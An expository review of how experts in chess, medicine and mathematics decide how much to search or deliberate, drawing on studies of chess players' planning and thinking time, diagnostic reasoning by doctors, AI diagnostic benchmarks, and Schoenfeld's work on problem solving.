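1. Before searching, it drops some patterns at random, such as a row of three in one part of the board, and ignores them from then on. This represents lapses of attention.
2. It scores positions by counting patterns, giving each kind a weight, and then adds some random error. Three in a row counts for more than two, for example, and pieces near the centre earn extra points.
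3. It looks at the possible moves and *prunes* those that score much worse than the best one, meaning that it does not examine them further.
4. It goes to the end of the line that currently looks best for both players, adds the possible next moves there, and updates the scores of the earlier positions. This is *best-first search*. The new scores may make another line look better, in which case the search switches to that line.
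5. After each round it either stops, with a fixed probability, or repeats steps 3 and 4. When it stops, it plays the move with the best score.

Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted the model to each person's moves. They measured the person's planning depth as the length of the best line at the end of the search. In a test with 40 people, the model correctly predicted 41 per cent of the moves left out of the fitting. It also predicted, less closely, how long people took and where they looked on the board.

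Thirty people then played for five sessions, and their Elo rating rose by about 90 points. The model attributes 36 points of this gain to deeper planning and 46 to fewer missed patterns, with 6.6 points lost to slightly worse evaluation of positions. About 15 points remain unexplained, and the margins of error are wide. Estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session even though people played faster in later sessions, so longer thinking time does not explain the increase.

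In a second experiment, another thirty people played with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. They planned more deeply when they had more time, but they did not play better. According to the model, they also missed more patterns at the longest limit, which cancelled the benefit of looking further ahead. Using depth of search to measure the quality of decisions could therefore mislead.

The main worry is that nobody observed planning depth directly. An experienced player who has learned that a certain arrangement of pieces usually wins may choose the same move as someone who worked out the win step by step. If the model's patterns don't include that arrangement, the model may overestimate how deeply she plans. Skill went with deeper planning in all of the several versions of the model that van Opheusden and colleagues tried, but they acknowledge that they cannot rule out an effect of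 patterns they did not include.

The estimated depths of four to six moves are also higher than the players reported. One reason is that the model stops at random, so it often keeps searching after its choice of move has settled. With a more sensible stopping rule, the estimates fell, but depth still increased with skill.

The result also holds outside the laboratory. Over their first 100 games, 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game came to plan more deeply and lapse less often. Their evaluation of positions improved too, perhaps because it was worse to begin with. However, the "experts" in the laboratory had played for only about three and a half hours, and *Searching for answers* (2023), a commentary on the study, describes the game as relatively simple. Van Opheusden and colleagues expect knowledge of patterns to account for more of an expert's advantage in chess, where the important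 patterns are less obvious.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies compared different ranges of players. Search depth increases with skill in studies that include beginners or ordinary club players, including those by Charness, Gobet and van Opheusden. De Groot and Saariluoma drew their surprising conclusions from differences among players who were already strong. These differences are harder to measure, and few grandmasters take part in experiments. Campitelli's results suggest that depth can continue to increase beyond expert level, but four players are too few to show that it usually does.

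The position also matters. Campitelli and Gobet concluded that strong players rely mostly on recognition when a position is simple or time is short, and search extensively when it is complex and they have time. The value of computation predicts the same pattern, because further search is less likely to change the choice in a simple position. Testing whether players divide their time this way requires comparing the same players across many positions.

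The number of nodes a player examines doesn't show how deep or broad the search was. Gobet's masters and class A players examined almost the same number of nodes, but the masters considered half as many first moves and followed them further ahead. In Campitelli's experiment, strong players did examine more nodes, mainly because they followed first moves further and along more branches, not because they considered more first moves.

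Stronger human players get better results partly by searching more, but players at every level leave almost all of the possible moves unexamined. A typical position has about a billion possible sequences of six plies. Campitelli's grandmaster examined 370 nodes in half an hour while looking more than 12 plies ahead. Chess programs examine hundreds of thousands of positions or more every second.

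## How do strong players decide how long to think?

Chess players spend longer on positions where thinking is likely to improve their move, and stronger players do this a little more consistently than weaker ones. But the time players spend only loosely tracks the likely benefit, and much of a strong player's advantage appears in the first few seconds. Researchers disagree about how much the best players gain by checking their first idea.

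### Twelve million online games

Russek and colleagues studied 12.49 million games played in 2019 on Lichess, a website that records how long players take over every move. They left out the first 14 plies of each game, which players often know by heart. For each remaining position, they used the chess program Stockfish to find two moves. The first was the move it rates highest after searching one ply deep, which means scoring the position after each possible move and looking no further. The second was the move it rates highest after searching 15 plies deep, a depth at which it plays better than a grandmaster.

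They defined the *benefit of computation* as the difference in the player's chance of winning between these two moves, as estimated by the deeper search. If the quick move gives the player a 40 per cent chance of winning and the best move gives 60 per cent, the benefit is 0.2. If both searches pick the same move, the benefit is zero. In one example, the quick search picks a queen move that captures a pawn. The deeper search shows that this takes the queen away from Black's king and lets White sacrifice a rook and force checkmate, so Black should offer to exchange queens instead.

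Players thought longer when the benefit was greater, under all eleven time limits in the data. When each player had 600 seconds for the game, average thinking time rose by about 6.7 seconds as the benefit went from 0 to 0.4. This is a substantial shift, since a player who makes 40 moves in such a game averages at most 15 seconds per move. In 60-second games, the rise was about 0.67 seconds.

These are averages over a huge number of moves, and the link within a single game is weak. Russek and colleagues ranked each player's moves in a game by thinking time and by how much thinking helped, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the player always spent longer where thinking helped more, and 0 would mean no relationship. Typical correlations were about 0.08 to 0.20, depending on the time limit and the player's rating. Even a correlation of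 0.20 accounts for only 4 per cent of the variation in the rankings. Many other things affect how long a move takes, such as whether the player had already worked out a reply during the opponent's turn.

The correlation rises with rating, although Russek and colleagues call the change modest. They think stronger players use their time more strategically. The correlation could also rise because Stockfish's one-ply move resembles a strong player's first idea more than a weak player's, which would make the measure more accurate for strong players. To test this, they replaced that move with the choice of a program trained to imitate lower-rated players, and the correlation still rose with rating.

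That test doesn't rule out the possibility that stronger players follow the measure more closely partly because they can make better use of the time. The measure assumes that thinking finds the best move, but a beginner might look at Black's queen for ten minutes and never see the checkmate. Moving quickly would then be sensible, even though the measured benefit of thinking is large.

### What players can know in advance

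Players don't know what thinking will reveal when they decide whether to think, so Russek and colleagues also calculated an *expected* benefit. They assumed that a player starts with a rough score for each of five promising moves and some idea of how wrong each score could be. The expected benefit is high when the scores are close or very uncertain, because any of several moves might turn out to be best.

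This predicted thinking time better than the actual benefit did. It predicted thinking time even in positions where thinking longer had no actual benefit because the quick move was already best. In one such position, the quick search rates the right king move only slightly above the alternatives, and a deeper search shows that no other move stops White's plan. Thinking for a minute may still be worthwhile, then, even if the player ends up playing the first move that came to mind.

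Russek and colleagues also used the results of the games to measure what thinking costs. Let *V*(*T*, *U*) be the share of games won by players who have *T* seconds left and a position of strength *U*. Spending *t* seconds to improve the position by *b* is worthwhile as long as

*V*(*T* − *t*, *U* + *b*) ≥ *V*(*T*, *U*)

The data show that using another second to think hurts a player more the longer they have already thought, and more when little time remains. Real players thought longer when the benefit of thinking was larger, though each equal increase in benefit added less thinking time, and they took more time in slower games. A player who weighed the benefit of thinking against the lost time would do the same.

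The rule implies that players should speed up steadily as their time runs down, but real players were slowest in the middle of the game. They also departed from the rule by playing at different speeds under different time limits, even when they had the same time left and the same benefit from thinking. Russek and colleagues suggest that players may rely on a habitual pace for each type of game.

The whole analysis depends on using a chess program to represent human thought. It models thinking as a single step that reveals the true value of every move, whereas people think gradually and can stop at any point. Even the expected benefit relies on the deep search, because Russek and colleagues set the uncertainty of each score to the gap between its one-ply and 15-ply values, which no player could know. Their main results held when they used other programs and other ways of scoring positions,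 so the results probably don't depend on a peculiarity of Stockfish. But all these methods rely on the assumption that people search roughly as programs do.

### Blitz and slow chess

If strong players mainly recognize good moves, they should play nearly as well in a hurry. In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, Burns (2004) tested this with results from blitz tournaments, where each game lasts five minutes, less than 5 per cent of the normal time. Players can search very little at that speed, yet in one of three samples their blitz results accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in their ratings. Burns concluded that differences in skill come largely from fast processes such as recognition, though he accepted that search also matters.

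Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, point out that the figure ranged from 64 to 81 per cent, which leaves a fair amount unexplained. A more basic limitation is that a high correlation shows that the same people win at both speeds, not that they play equally well at both. If everyone made twice as many mistakes in blitz, the ranking would stay the same.

Vidulich and Tsang studied 20 grandmasters who had played both slow and blitz games at the Dutch tournament in Wijk aan Zee in 1998 or 1999. They matched 104 pairs of games, so that each player faced the same opponents at both speeds, and used a chess program to measure how much worse each move was than the best one available. On average, players lost the equivalent of 0.20 pawns per move in the slow games, with about three minutes per move, and 0.38 in blitz, with about 7.5 seconds per move. Eighteen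 of the 20 did worse in blitz.

Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, found that rating differences predict results less well as time limits get shorter, both on an online chess server and in world championship matches. They concluded that slow processes matter at least as much to strong players as to weak ones. Burns had also expected blitz to narrow the gap between players, but found that it did so less at higher levels. This narrowing is weaker evidence about search than the grandmasters' errors are, because rushing could also cause random slips that make ratings less predictive.

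### Taking the first option

*Take-the-first* is a heuristic for situations in which people have to come up with their own options. It has three parts:

1. Let the situation bring options to mind, starting with the one that seems to fit best.
2. Stop after a few.
3. Choose the first.

*Take The First* (Johnson and Raab, 2003) proposed the rule of choosing the first option that comes to mind, and tested it on athletes in a realistic sports situation. Athletes whose strategies produced fewer options made better and more consistent decisions. The explanation is that experienced people think of better options first. If the first option is usually the best, each later one is another chance to switch to something worse. But this is only a danger for people who can't reliably compare their options. A chess player who can work out which of two moves is better loses only time by considering the second.

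In a 2012 chess experiment by Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues, described by Vidulich and Tsang, players had five minutes to find the best move in tactical positions while thinking aloud. A computer evaluated both the first move they mentioned and the one they finally chose. The stronger players had an average rating of 2194 and the weaker ones 1836. Both groups' final moves were better than their first ones, especially in the harder positions, and overall players kept their first move only 45 per cent of the time.

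Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) object in *Intuition in chess* that a player's first spoken move is not really a first impression. In similar studies, players spent two or three minutes looking over the position before they proposed a move. This makes the experiment a poor test of intuition, but it doesn't weaken the case for deliberation. If the first moves already reflected some thought, deliberation probably improved on players' very first ideas by more than the experiment showed.

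### Two studies of the same four positions

In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, Medvegy, Raab and colleagues (2022) limited the time for the first move instead. They showed 34 players four positions, two tactical and two that called for a long-term plan. Players had 15 seconds to write down a move, 45 seconds to list other candidates, and four more minutes to make a final choice. Two grandmasters, with help from Stockfish, rated the moves from 1 (a blunder) to 5 (the best move).

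| Rating | Players | Average rating | Quality of moves | Candidates listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2400 and above | 10 | 2506 | 3.75 | 3.58 |
| 2000 to 2399 | 14 | 2227 | 3.26 | 3.04 |
| Below 2000 | 10 | 1659 | 2.60 | 2.75 |

Across all players, average move quality rose from 3.05 out of 5 after 15 seconds to 3.36 at the end. Players rated below 2400 improved with the extra time, but those rated 2400 or above did not, even though their average of 3.75 left them room to improve. The top players were also the only ones whose first move was significantly better than their second and third. Both results fit take-the-first.

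However, the evidence that the top players differed from the others in how much they gained is weak. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07), and the result for the top group is based on ten people and four positions. The grandmasters at Wijk aan Zee, who played far more moves, clearly did better with more time.

Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the experiment online with 92 members of the German chess association's mailing list. They recruited weaker players, with an average rating below 2000, to find out how much skill the rule requires. The players' first moves were not significantly better than their later ones (*p* = 0.159), and they kept their first move in only 37.3 per cent of cases. Average quality rose from 2.32 under time pressure to 2.93 without it. Raab and colleagues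 nevertheless write that intuitive choices were no worse than deliberate ones, which is hard to reconcile with those averages.

The replication supports the claim that take-the-first is unreliable for ordinary club players. It can't confirm that the best players gain nothing from more time, because it included no players at that level.

In both studies, stronger players tended to list more candidate moves, although the take-the-first heuristic predicts fewer. The difference was not significant in the first study, but in the replication higher-rated players listed more moves in both tactical positions, whichever kind of rating Raab and colleagues used. This seems to conflict with Gobet's finding that masters consider fewer first moves than class A players. The 45-second limit may explain the apparent conflict, since players who think faster can write down more moves in that time. Listing a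 move also takes much less effort than analysing it.

The original study and the replication used the same four positions, which makes them easier to compare, but any peculiarity of those positions affects both. One of the two "strategic" positions also has a good tactical move. Another position has six good moves, so a player can switch between them without gaining much. Raab and colleagues also found that the "best" move depends on whether they use the program's evaluation, the grandmasters' ratings, or the choices of the players in the original games.

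### What skill adds

The best evidence that skill improves first impressions comes from an experiment that gave players too little time to search far. Chassy and colleagues showed 63 players, from candidate masters to some of the best in the world, 56 positions for five seconds each. The players then judged which side was better, and by how much, on a seven-point scale. Players' ratings accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in their errors, and the stronger players did not take longer to answer. The task did not require players to choose a move, but seeing at once who is winning helps with that too.

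The same advantage appears in the moves players choose in online games. In *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues picked two positions that had each occurred more than 12,000 times on Lichess. Players with more time did not choose better moves in the position where the benefit of computation was zero, but they did in the second, where it was about 0.15. Weaker players improved most in this second position, while stronger players already chose quite good moves in the fastest games and improved less. These are only two positions, and players choose their own time limits, so those who prefer slow games may differ in other ways.

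There is less evidence that skill improves judgement of when to continue. The correlations on Lichess rise only slightly with rating. Chang and Lane, as summarized by Vidulich and Tsang, found that even in blitz, players spend considerable time on a few selected moves, and that players rated around 2350 do so more than players rated around 1650. This is consistent with good judgement, but it doesn't by itself show that they chose the right moves to think about.

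Stronger players probably gain from both better first ideas and better use of further thought, but better first ideas seem to account for more of their advantage. Having a better first idea reduces the need to think further but doesn't remove it. In the experiment by Moxley and colleagues, the stronger players kept their first move in 73 per cent of the easy positions, compared with 50 per cent for the weaker players. In the hard positions, the stronger players kept it only 22 per cent of the time, about the same as the weaker players.

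## Do expert doctors gather more information before a diagnosis?

Experienced doctors diagnose more accurately than students, usually because they are more likely to think of the right illness early and so to ask the questions that matter, rather than because they collect more information or consider more illnesses. Much of a strong chess player's advantage also lies in better first ideas. In medicine, however, scans cost money and take time, and some tests can harm the patient, so a doctor who reaches the same diagnosis with fewer tests has done better.

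### Testing a few hypotheses

*What every teacher needs to know about clinical reasoning* (Eva, 2004) describes a 43-year-old woman who arrives at an emergency department at two in the morning with sudden shortness of breath and chest pain that gets worse when she breathes in deeply. She has coughed up small amounts of blood for several days and has recently had fever, chills and a sore throat.

The doctor quickly thinks of two explanations, pneumonia and a blood clot in the lungs. The sore throat suggests pneumonia, and the blood suggests a clot. The doctor then works out what else each explanation predicts. Clots often form in a leg vein, so the doctor might ask about a swollen calf or a recent operation. Pneumonia usually shows up on a chest X-ray. If the findings rule out both explanations, the doctor has to think of another. This is *hypothetico-deductive reasoning*, which means forming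 a few hypotheses early and then looking for the findings each one predicts.

The standard rule for revising a diagnosis is Bayes's theorem, which Elstein and Schwarz (2002), in *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making*, present as a guide to how doctors should reason, not a description of how they do. The strength of a piece of evidence is its *likelihood ratio*, or how many times more common a finding is in people with the disease than in people without it. The rule is:

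odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

Suppose the doctor puts the chance of a clot at 20 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 4, and would treat the patient if the chance were above 10 per cent. A scan has a likelihood ratio of 10 if positive and 0.1 if negative. A positive scan raises the chance to 71 per cent and a negative one lowers it to about 2 per cent, so the result determines whether the patient gets treatment.

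If the doctor had put the chance at 1 per cent before the scan, a positive result would have raised it only to 9 per cent, too low to treat. If the doctor had put it at 60 per cent, a negative result would have lowered it only to 13 per cent, still high enough to treat. In both cases the scan has no value because its result would not change the treatment decision. A doctor who can move the estimate from 20 per cent to 1 or 60 per cent by asking good questions therefore needs fewer scans.

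### The same method at every level

In the early 1970s, researchers at Michigan State University and McMaster University began observing doctors and students as they examined standardized patients, usually actors trained to present a particular illness. Participants at Michigan State thought aloud during the examination, while those at McMaster watched a video of it afterwards and recalled their thoughts. Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka published the Michigan State research in 1978 as *Medical Problem Solving*.

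Both groups found that doctors formed several hypotheses within minutes and then gathered information to test them, but students did the same. According to *Research in clinical reasoning* (Norman, 2005), experts had better hypotheses than students, but they didn't have more of them or think of them sooner. People whose first hypotheses were accurate were much more likely to reach the right diagnosis. *LCS* (Feltovich, Johnson and colleagues) adds that experienced and inexperienced people kept about the same number of hypotheses in mind. The Michigan State group did find that experts interpreted the patient's symptoms and test results more accurately.

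These results unsettled researchers who had hoped to find a general skill of clinical problem solving that medical schools could teach and test. The correlation between success on one case and success on another was typically only 0.1 to 0.3, so one accounted for at most 9 per cent of the variation in the other. A general skill should have produced a stronger correlation. Elstein called the weak correlation between cases *content specificity*. Accuracy seemed to depend mainly on what a doctor knew about the particular illness.

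Some critics also doubted that experts were testing hypotheses at all. *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition*, a history of the dispute, quotes a 1985 objection by Christine McGuire. McGuire argued that a doctor who thinks of a diagnosis moments after meeting a patient is probably matching the patient to a familiar pattern.

### Illness scripts and remembered cases

Researchers then turned to what experts know, and some proposed that doctors store *illness scripts*, story-like accounts of a typical case of a disease. A script for a clot in the lungs might begin with an operation and a week in bed, followed by a sore calf and then sudden breathlessness. A doctor with such a script knows what to ask next without working it out from physiology.

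In 1990, Henk Schmidt and colleagues suggested that doctors acquire three kinds of knowledge in turn. As students they learn how diseases work, as junior doctors they build scripts, and with experience they add memories of individual patients. Vimla Patel and Guy Groen gave experts and relative novices written cases to explain. The experts used the information more selectively and drew more conclusions from it, but they mentioned less basic science. They seem to keep that knowledge in reserve. On very difficult kidney cases, Norman found that specialists used far more basic science than novices did and were much more successful.

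Remembering earlier patients can help or mislead doctors. Eva describes experiments in which doctors diagnosed skin conditions more accurately when they had already seen a similar case. In another experiment, even an irrelevant similarity to an earlier patient, such as also being a banker, affected the diagnosis.

Researchers also tried to repeat de Groot's memory experiments with doctors, but expert doctors usually remembered no more about a patient than novices did. According to Norman, this is because a chess player must keep track of every piece, whereas a doctor gains little from collecting and remembering a lot of information about a patient. Kidney medicine is a partial exception because its specialists must interpret many related laboratory results.

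The prevailing view is that doctors combine recognition and analysis. Elstein and Schwarz suggest that doctors solve easy cases by recognition and test hypotheses systematically in difficult ones. The same case can be easy for a specialist and difficult for a student, so the student may need a long search where the specialist needs almost none. Eva thinks both kinds of reasoning contribute to nearly every diagnosis, with recognition dominating at first and analysis later.

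An experiment with psychology students learning to read heart tracings supports teaching people to use both similarity and analysis of features. Some students were told to trust their sense of similarity, some to consider the features of each tracing, and some to do both. The students who did both were the most accurate, and the other two groups did equally well. Earlier work suggested that students who relied on analysis alone noticed so many features that they struggled to settle on one diagnosis.

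### How much information do experts collect?

Elstein and Schwarz point out that a doctor may collect all the information and still misinterpret it, or collect too little but interpret it correctly.

*Teaching Diagnostic Skills* (Nendaz, Raetzo and colleagues, 2000) describes a Swiss experiment that used two cases to test 155 medical students, residents (qualified doctors in specialist training) and general internists. Some participants read a summary of all the important findings. The others learned only the main complaint, such as "a 26-year-old man is coughing up blood", and had to request everything else one item at a time. That man had testicular cancer that had spread to his lungs. The other patient was a young woman whose cough came from chronic sinusitis.

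| Correct diagnoses | Given a full summary | Had to ask for information |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 36% | 10% |
| Residents | 81% | 47% |
| General internists | 100% | 59% |

Participants who had to ask for findings requested an average of 19 in the first case and 22 in the second, and this number did not differ with experience. The summaries contained only 12 and 11 findings, so these participants were not asking for too little. Those who reached the right diagnosis requested an average of 2.9 of the findings that experts considered critical, compared with 2.0 for those who got it wrong. The participants who were right may have asked for these findings because they already suspected the right illness.

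The internists may have been better than their score suggests. Many of them admitted the man to hospital as soon as they found serious lung disease, without trying to diagnose it further. This counted as a wrong answer, but a doctor has little reason to keep asking questions if the next step will be the same whatever the answers. The experiment also used only two cases, so it can't show that experts and novices generally gather the same amount of information.

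Other studies suggest that experts sometimes need less information. *The clinically excellent primary care physician* (Lee, Wright and Wolfe, 2016) describes an experiment in which 21 experienced primary care doctors worked through ten cases, and the most skilled often reached the right diagnosis with less information. However, it also describes a later seven-case study by Nendaz in which people who considered more illnesses at the start were more accurate. This is harder to reconcile with Elstein's results, although considering several illnesses at first may help if the doctor can quickly discard the unlikely ones. Doctors usually consider only a few anyway. *Tracing the decision-making process of physicians with a Decision Process Matrix* (Hausmann, Zulian and colleagues, 2016) reports an average of 3.2 suspected diagnoses per case among residents handling 55 real emergency cases.

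Reading X-rays requires a different kind of search, because the doctor has all the information in view from the start. In *A think-aloud study to inform the design of radiograph interpretation practice*, Yoon, Boutis and colleagues (2020) asked seven medical students and four experts (three senior residents and a radiologist) to look for fractures in X-rays of children's elbows. The experts got 73 per cent of their cases right and the students 36 per cent, although the experts' cases were harder overall. The experts were also faster, taking 93 seconds per case compared with the students' 126.

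The experts recognized fractures at a glance in 43 per cent of cases, compared with 18 per cent for the students, but they also searched the image feature by feature more often, in 65 per cent of cases compared with 9 per cent. The search figures exaggerate the difference, because Yoon and colleagues counted a search as purposeful only if the person used technical terms or named relevant things that were absent, which students rarely do. The times are also imperfect. They run until the start of the next case, so they include reading the feedback, which may have taken students longer because they had more to learn.

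Participants searched purposefully more often when the X-ray was normal. They usually stopped once they found a fracture, but with a normal X-ray they had no obvious place to stop and were less certain of their answer. A doctor may therefore search almost exhaustively before concluding that something isn't there.

### Does it help to slow down?

*The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis* lists stopping too early as a common cause of diagnostic error. Telling doctors to take more time does not seem to fix this by itself.

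In *The Etiology of Diagnostic Errors* (2014), Norman, Sherbino and colleagues gave 204 Canadian residents 20 cases on a computer. They told the 2010 residents to work as quickly as possible without making mistakes, and the 2011 residents to be careful, thorough and reflective. The careful group spent 89 seconds per case and the quick group 69, but their accuracy was almost the same, at 45.0 and 44.5 per cent. Residents in both groups spent about 17 seconds longer on the cases they got wrong. People naturally spend longer on cases that puzzle them, so this doesn't mean that thinking caused the errors.

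Sílvia Mamede and colleagues have tested a more specific procedure called *deliberate reflection*. The doctor writes down a first diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, the findings that count against it, and the expected findings that are missing. The doctor then does the same for some alternative diagnoses and ranks them all. In *Effects of reflective practice on the accuracy of medical diagnoses*, Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte (2008) had 42 Brazilian residents diagnose 16 cases. Reflection made them more accurate on complex, unusual cases but had no effect on simple ones.

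In 2010, Mamede and colleagues showed that reflection can also correct a misleading first impression. They had 36 Dutch residents evaluate some diagnoses, and later gave them new cases that looked similar but had a different cause. Second-year residents, unlike first-year residents, tended to give the earlier diagnosis by mistake, so a little experience had made them more vulnerable to a false resemblance. Going back over the misleading cases with a structured reflection procedure improved their accuracy and partly made up for this effect.

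Reflection can't supply knowledge that a doctor lacks. In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) gave 90 German medical students six simulated patients who were short of breath. Some students only made a diagnosis. Others also had to write down and rank every illness they considered, either unaided or using a list of 17 possible illnesses that included the right one in only half the cases.

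| Condition | Correct diagnoses | Time per case | Tests used, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 49% | 2 min 59 s | 24.1 |
| Wrote down alternatives | 53% | 3 min 28 s | 22.0 |
| List without the right illness | 43% | 4 min 20 s | 23.4 |
| List with the right illness | 75% | 3 min 52 s | 23.1 |

Students whose list omitted the right illness took the longest. They were more confident than those who simply made a diagnosis but, if anything, slightly less accurate. The number of tests hardly differed between conditions because students used most of them in every condition, probably because each required only a click. The list improved accuracy only when it supplied a hypothesis that students might have missed.

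Extra thought is most useful to people who know enough to reconsider a difficult case. The residents in Norman's trial were told only to be careful in general, and had no method for finding what they had overlooked. Mamede's procedure provided one, though there was little to correct in simple cases.

### Evidence from hospitals

Experiments with written cases leave out real patients, bills and consequences. Comparisons between doctors based on ordinary hospital records are often misleading, because the best doctors may treat the sickest patients. Doyle, Ewer and Wagner (2010), in *Returns to Physician Human Capital*, avoided this problem by studying a hospital for American veterans that assigned patients to one of two teams by the last digit of their social security number, which has nothing to do with how ill they are. One team's doctors came from one of the best medical schools in the country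 and the other's from a lower-ranked school. Both teams used the same facilities and support staff.

Among nearly 30,000 patients, those who saw the team from the higher-ranked school had hospital stays that cost 10 to 25 per cent less, with no difference in health outcomes. Most of the saving came from diagnostic testing, because the other team ordered more tests and took longer to order them. The gap was widest for serious conditions.

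This is some of the best evidence that more capable doctors can get the same results with less search. But it compares only two teams, and a medical school's rank is an indirect measure of its doctors' skill. The schools may also have differed in which tests they taught doctors to order routinely. And the team that ordered fewer tests did not get better outcomes.

In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) studied how radiologists in the American veterans' health system diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays. Some radiologists diagnosed it much more often than others, even when chance largely determined who read which X-ray. Those who diagnosed it more often also missed more cases, as shown by patients who went home without a diagnosis and soon turned out to have pneumonia. If the radiologists were equally skilled and differed only in how much evidence they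 required, those who diagnosed pneumonia more often should have missed fewer cases. The radiologists must therefore also differ in how well they read X-rays.

Chan and colleagues estimate that differences in skill account for 39 per cent of the variation in diagnoses. Their model also explains why less skilled radiologists diagnose pneumonia more often. Radiologists consider a missed case worse than a false alarm, so one who often can't tell whether a patient has pneumonia has good reason to diagnose it when in doubt. Less skilled doctors may order extra tests for a similar reason. If so, telling them to order fewer might save money but cause them to miss more illness, unless they also became better at judging what they see.

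### Buying information step by step

Some recent experiments require doctors and AI systems to request each piece of information, and record its cost. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, used 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or AI system can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the case file answers each request and makes up a plausible result if the file doesn't contain one. Each visit costs $300, however many questions it includes, and each test costs what a large American health system charges for it.

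| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

GPT-4o and o3 are OpenAI models, and o3 writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. Newer models have surpassed both. MAI-DxO is a set of instructions from Microsoft that makes a model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely illnesses, one picks the tests that best distinguish between them, and one looks for evidence against the most likely one. Another objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the last checks the panel's work.

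More accurate models generally spent more, and so did more accurate physicians, though less consistently. Nori and colleagues suggest that stronger models considered more illnesses and ordered tests to rule them out. But adding MAI-DxO to o3 cut the cost by about 70 per cent without losing accuracy, which means that much of o3's testing was unnecessary. For example, one patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 suspected that an antibiotic was the cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. With MAI-DxO, it asked the patient about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

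o3 may have spent so much partly because the basic instructions for the models were to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, and did not mention cost.

The comparison was harsh on the physicians. All 21 were generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience, and they could not use search engines, AI models or any other online source. Nori and colleagues banned these because the physicians could have found the published cases online. In practice, doctors can look things up, ask a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist. The physicians worked on only the 56 most recent cases, and the AI systems tended to do better on those than on the full set. None of the patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the benchmark can't measure how often extra testing leads to a false alarm.

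The gap was much smaller on more ordinary emergency cases. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber and colleagues, 2026) tested MIRA, a system built on older OpenAI models, using records of real patients with one of eight diagnoses. MIRA could take a history, order tests and prescribe treatment, while a second AI system played the patient, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*. A table published with *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) shows that, on the 311 cases physicians also attempted, MIRA got 87.8 per cent right and requested 53.5 per cent of the relevant procedures. The ten physicians got 78.1 per cent right and requested 38.3 per cent. In this experiment, the more accurate side collected more of the useful information, though these figures don't show how many useless tests either side ordered.

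*Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making* (Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier, 2026) used a simulator in which patients can get worse while the doctor or AI system is thinking. In the simplest case, a woman with diabetes has low blood sugar at home. An emergency physician solved the case in six steps. The physician measured her blood sugar early and treated her immediately. An AI agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took nearly 13 steps on average and gathered more information before treating her. But it needed 177 seconds, compared with 263 for the physician and an average of 285 for medical students.

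The agent took more steps because each one took less time, about 14 seconds compared with 44 for the physician. The agent played the case 60 times and the physician only once, so the physician's figures could easily have been different on another attempt. On harder emergency cases, the agent tended to order the most informative tests first, and its confidence roughly matched how often it was right. It also talked to patients less than the students or the physician did.

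## How do expert mathematicians control their search for a solution?

Mathematicians working on an unfamiliar problem often begin with several bad ideas, unlike strong chess players and experienced doctors, who often begin with a good one. The mathematicians who succeed seem to notice sooner when an idea isn't working. Much of the evidence comes from Alan Schoenfeld, a mathematician who in the 1970s began recording people as they solved problems. His samples were small, and later studies support only some of his conclusions.

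### Knowledge, strategies, control and beliefs

In *Mathematical Problem Solving* (1985), Schoenfeld attributes the success or failure of an attempt to solve a problem to four things: what people know, which strategies they use, how they monitor and direct their own work, and what they believe about mathematics and themselves. He explains in *Reflections on Problem Solving Theory and Practice* (2013) that an analysis that leaves out any of the four may miss the cause of a failure. He defines a problem as a task that the person does not already know how to do. Multiplying two 37-digit numbers is long and easy to get wrong, but it isn't a problem in this sense for someone who knows the method.

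Many of the strategies come from the mathematician George Pólya, whose *How to Solve It* (1945) gives advice such as looking at special cases. Schoenfeld found this advice too vague for students to follow. Which special cases are useful depends on the problem. To find the sum of 1/(1×2) + 1/(2×3) + … + 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)), students can try *n* = 1, 2 and 3, which gives 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 and suggests that the answer is *n*/(*n* + 1). But if the question is how a polynomial's roots change when its coefficients are reversed, trying *n* = 1, 2 and 3 may not help, and the useful special cases are polynomials that are easy to factor. Students therefore have to learn many specific versions of each strategy, and when to use each one.

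The third item, *control*, is how people divide their time and effort while working. Schoenfeld's lecture *Learning to Think Mathematically* gives the example of integrating *x*/(*x*² − 9). Half the students substituted *u* = *x*² − 9, which gives the answer in a line or two. Half of the others split the fraction into two simpler fractions, and half of those who remained used a trigonometric substitution. The students who chose the longer methods knew some fairly advanced calculus, but they had not checked whether an easier method would work.

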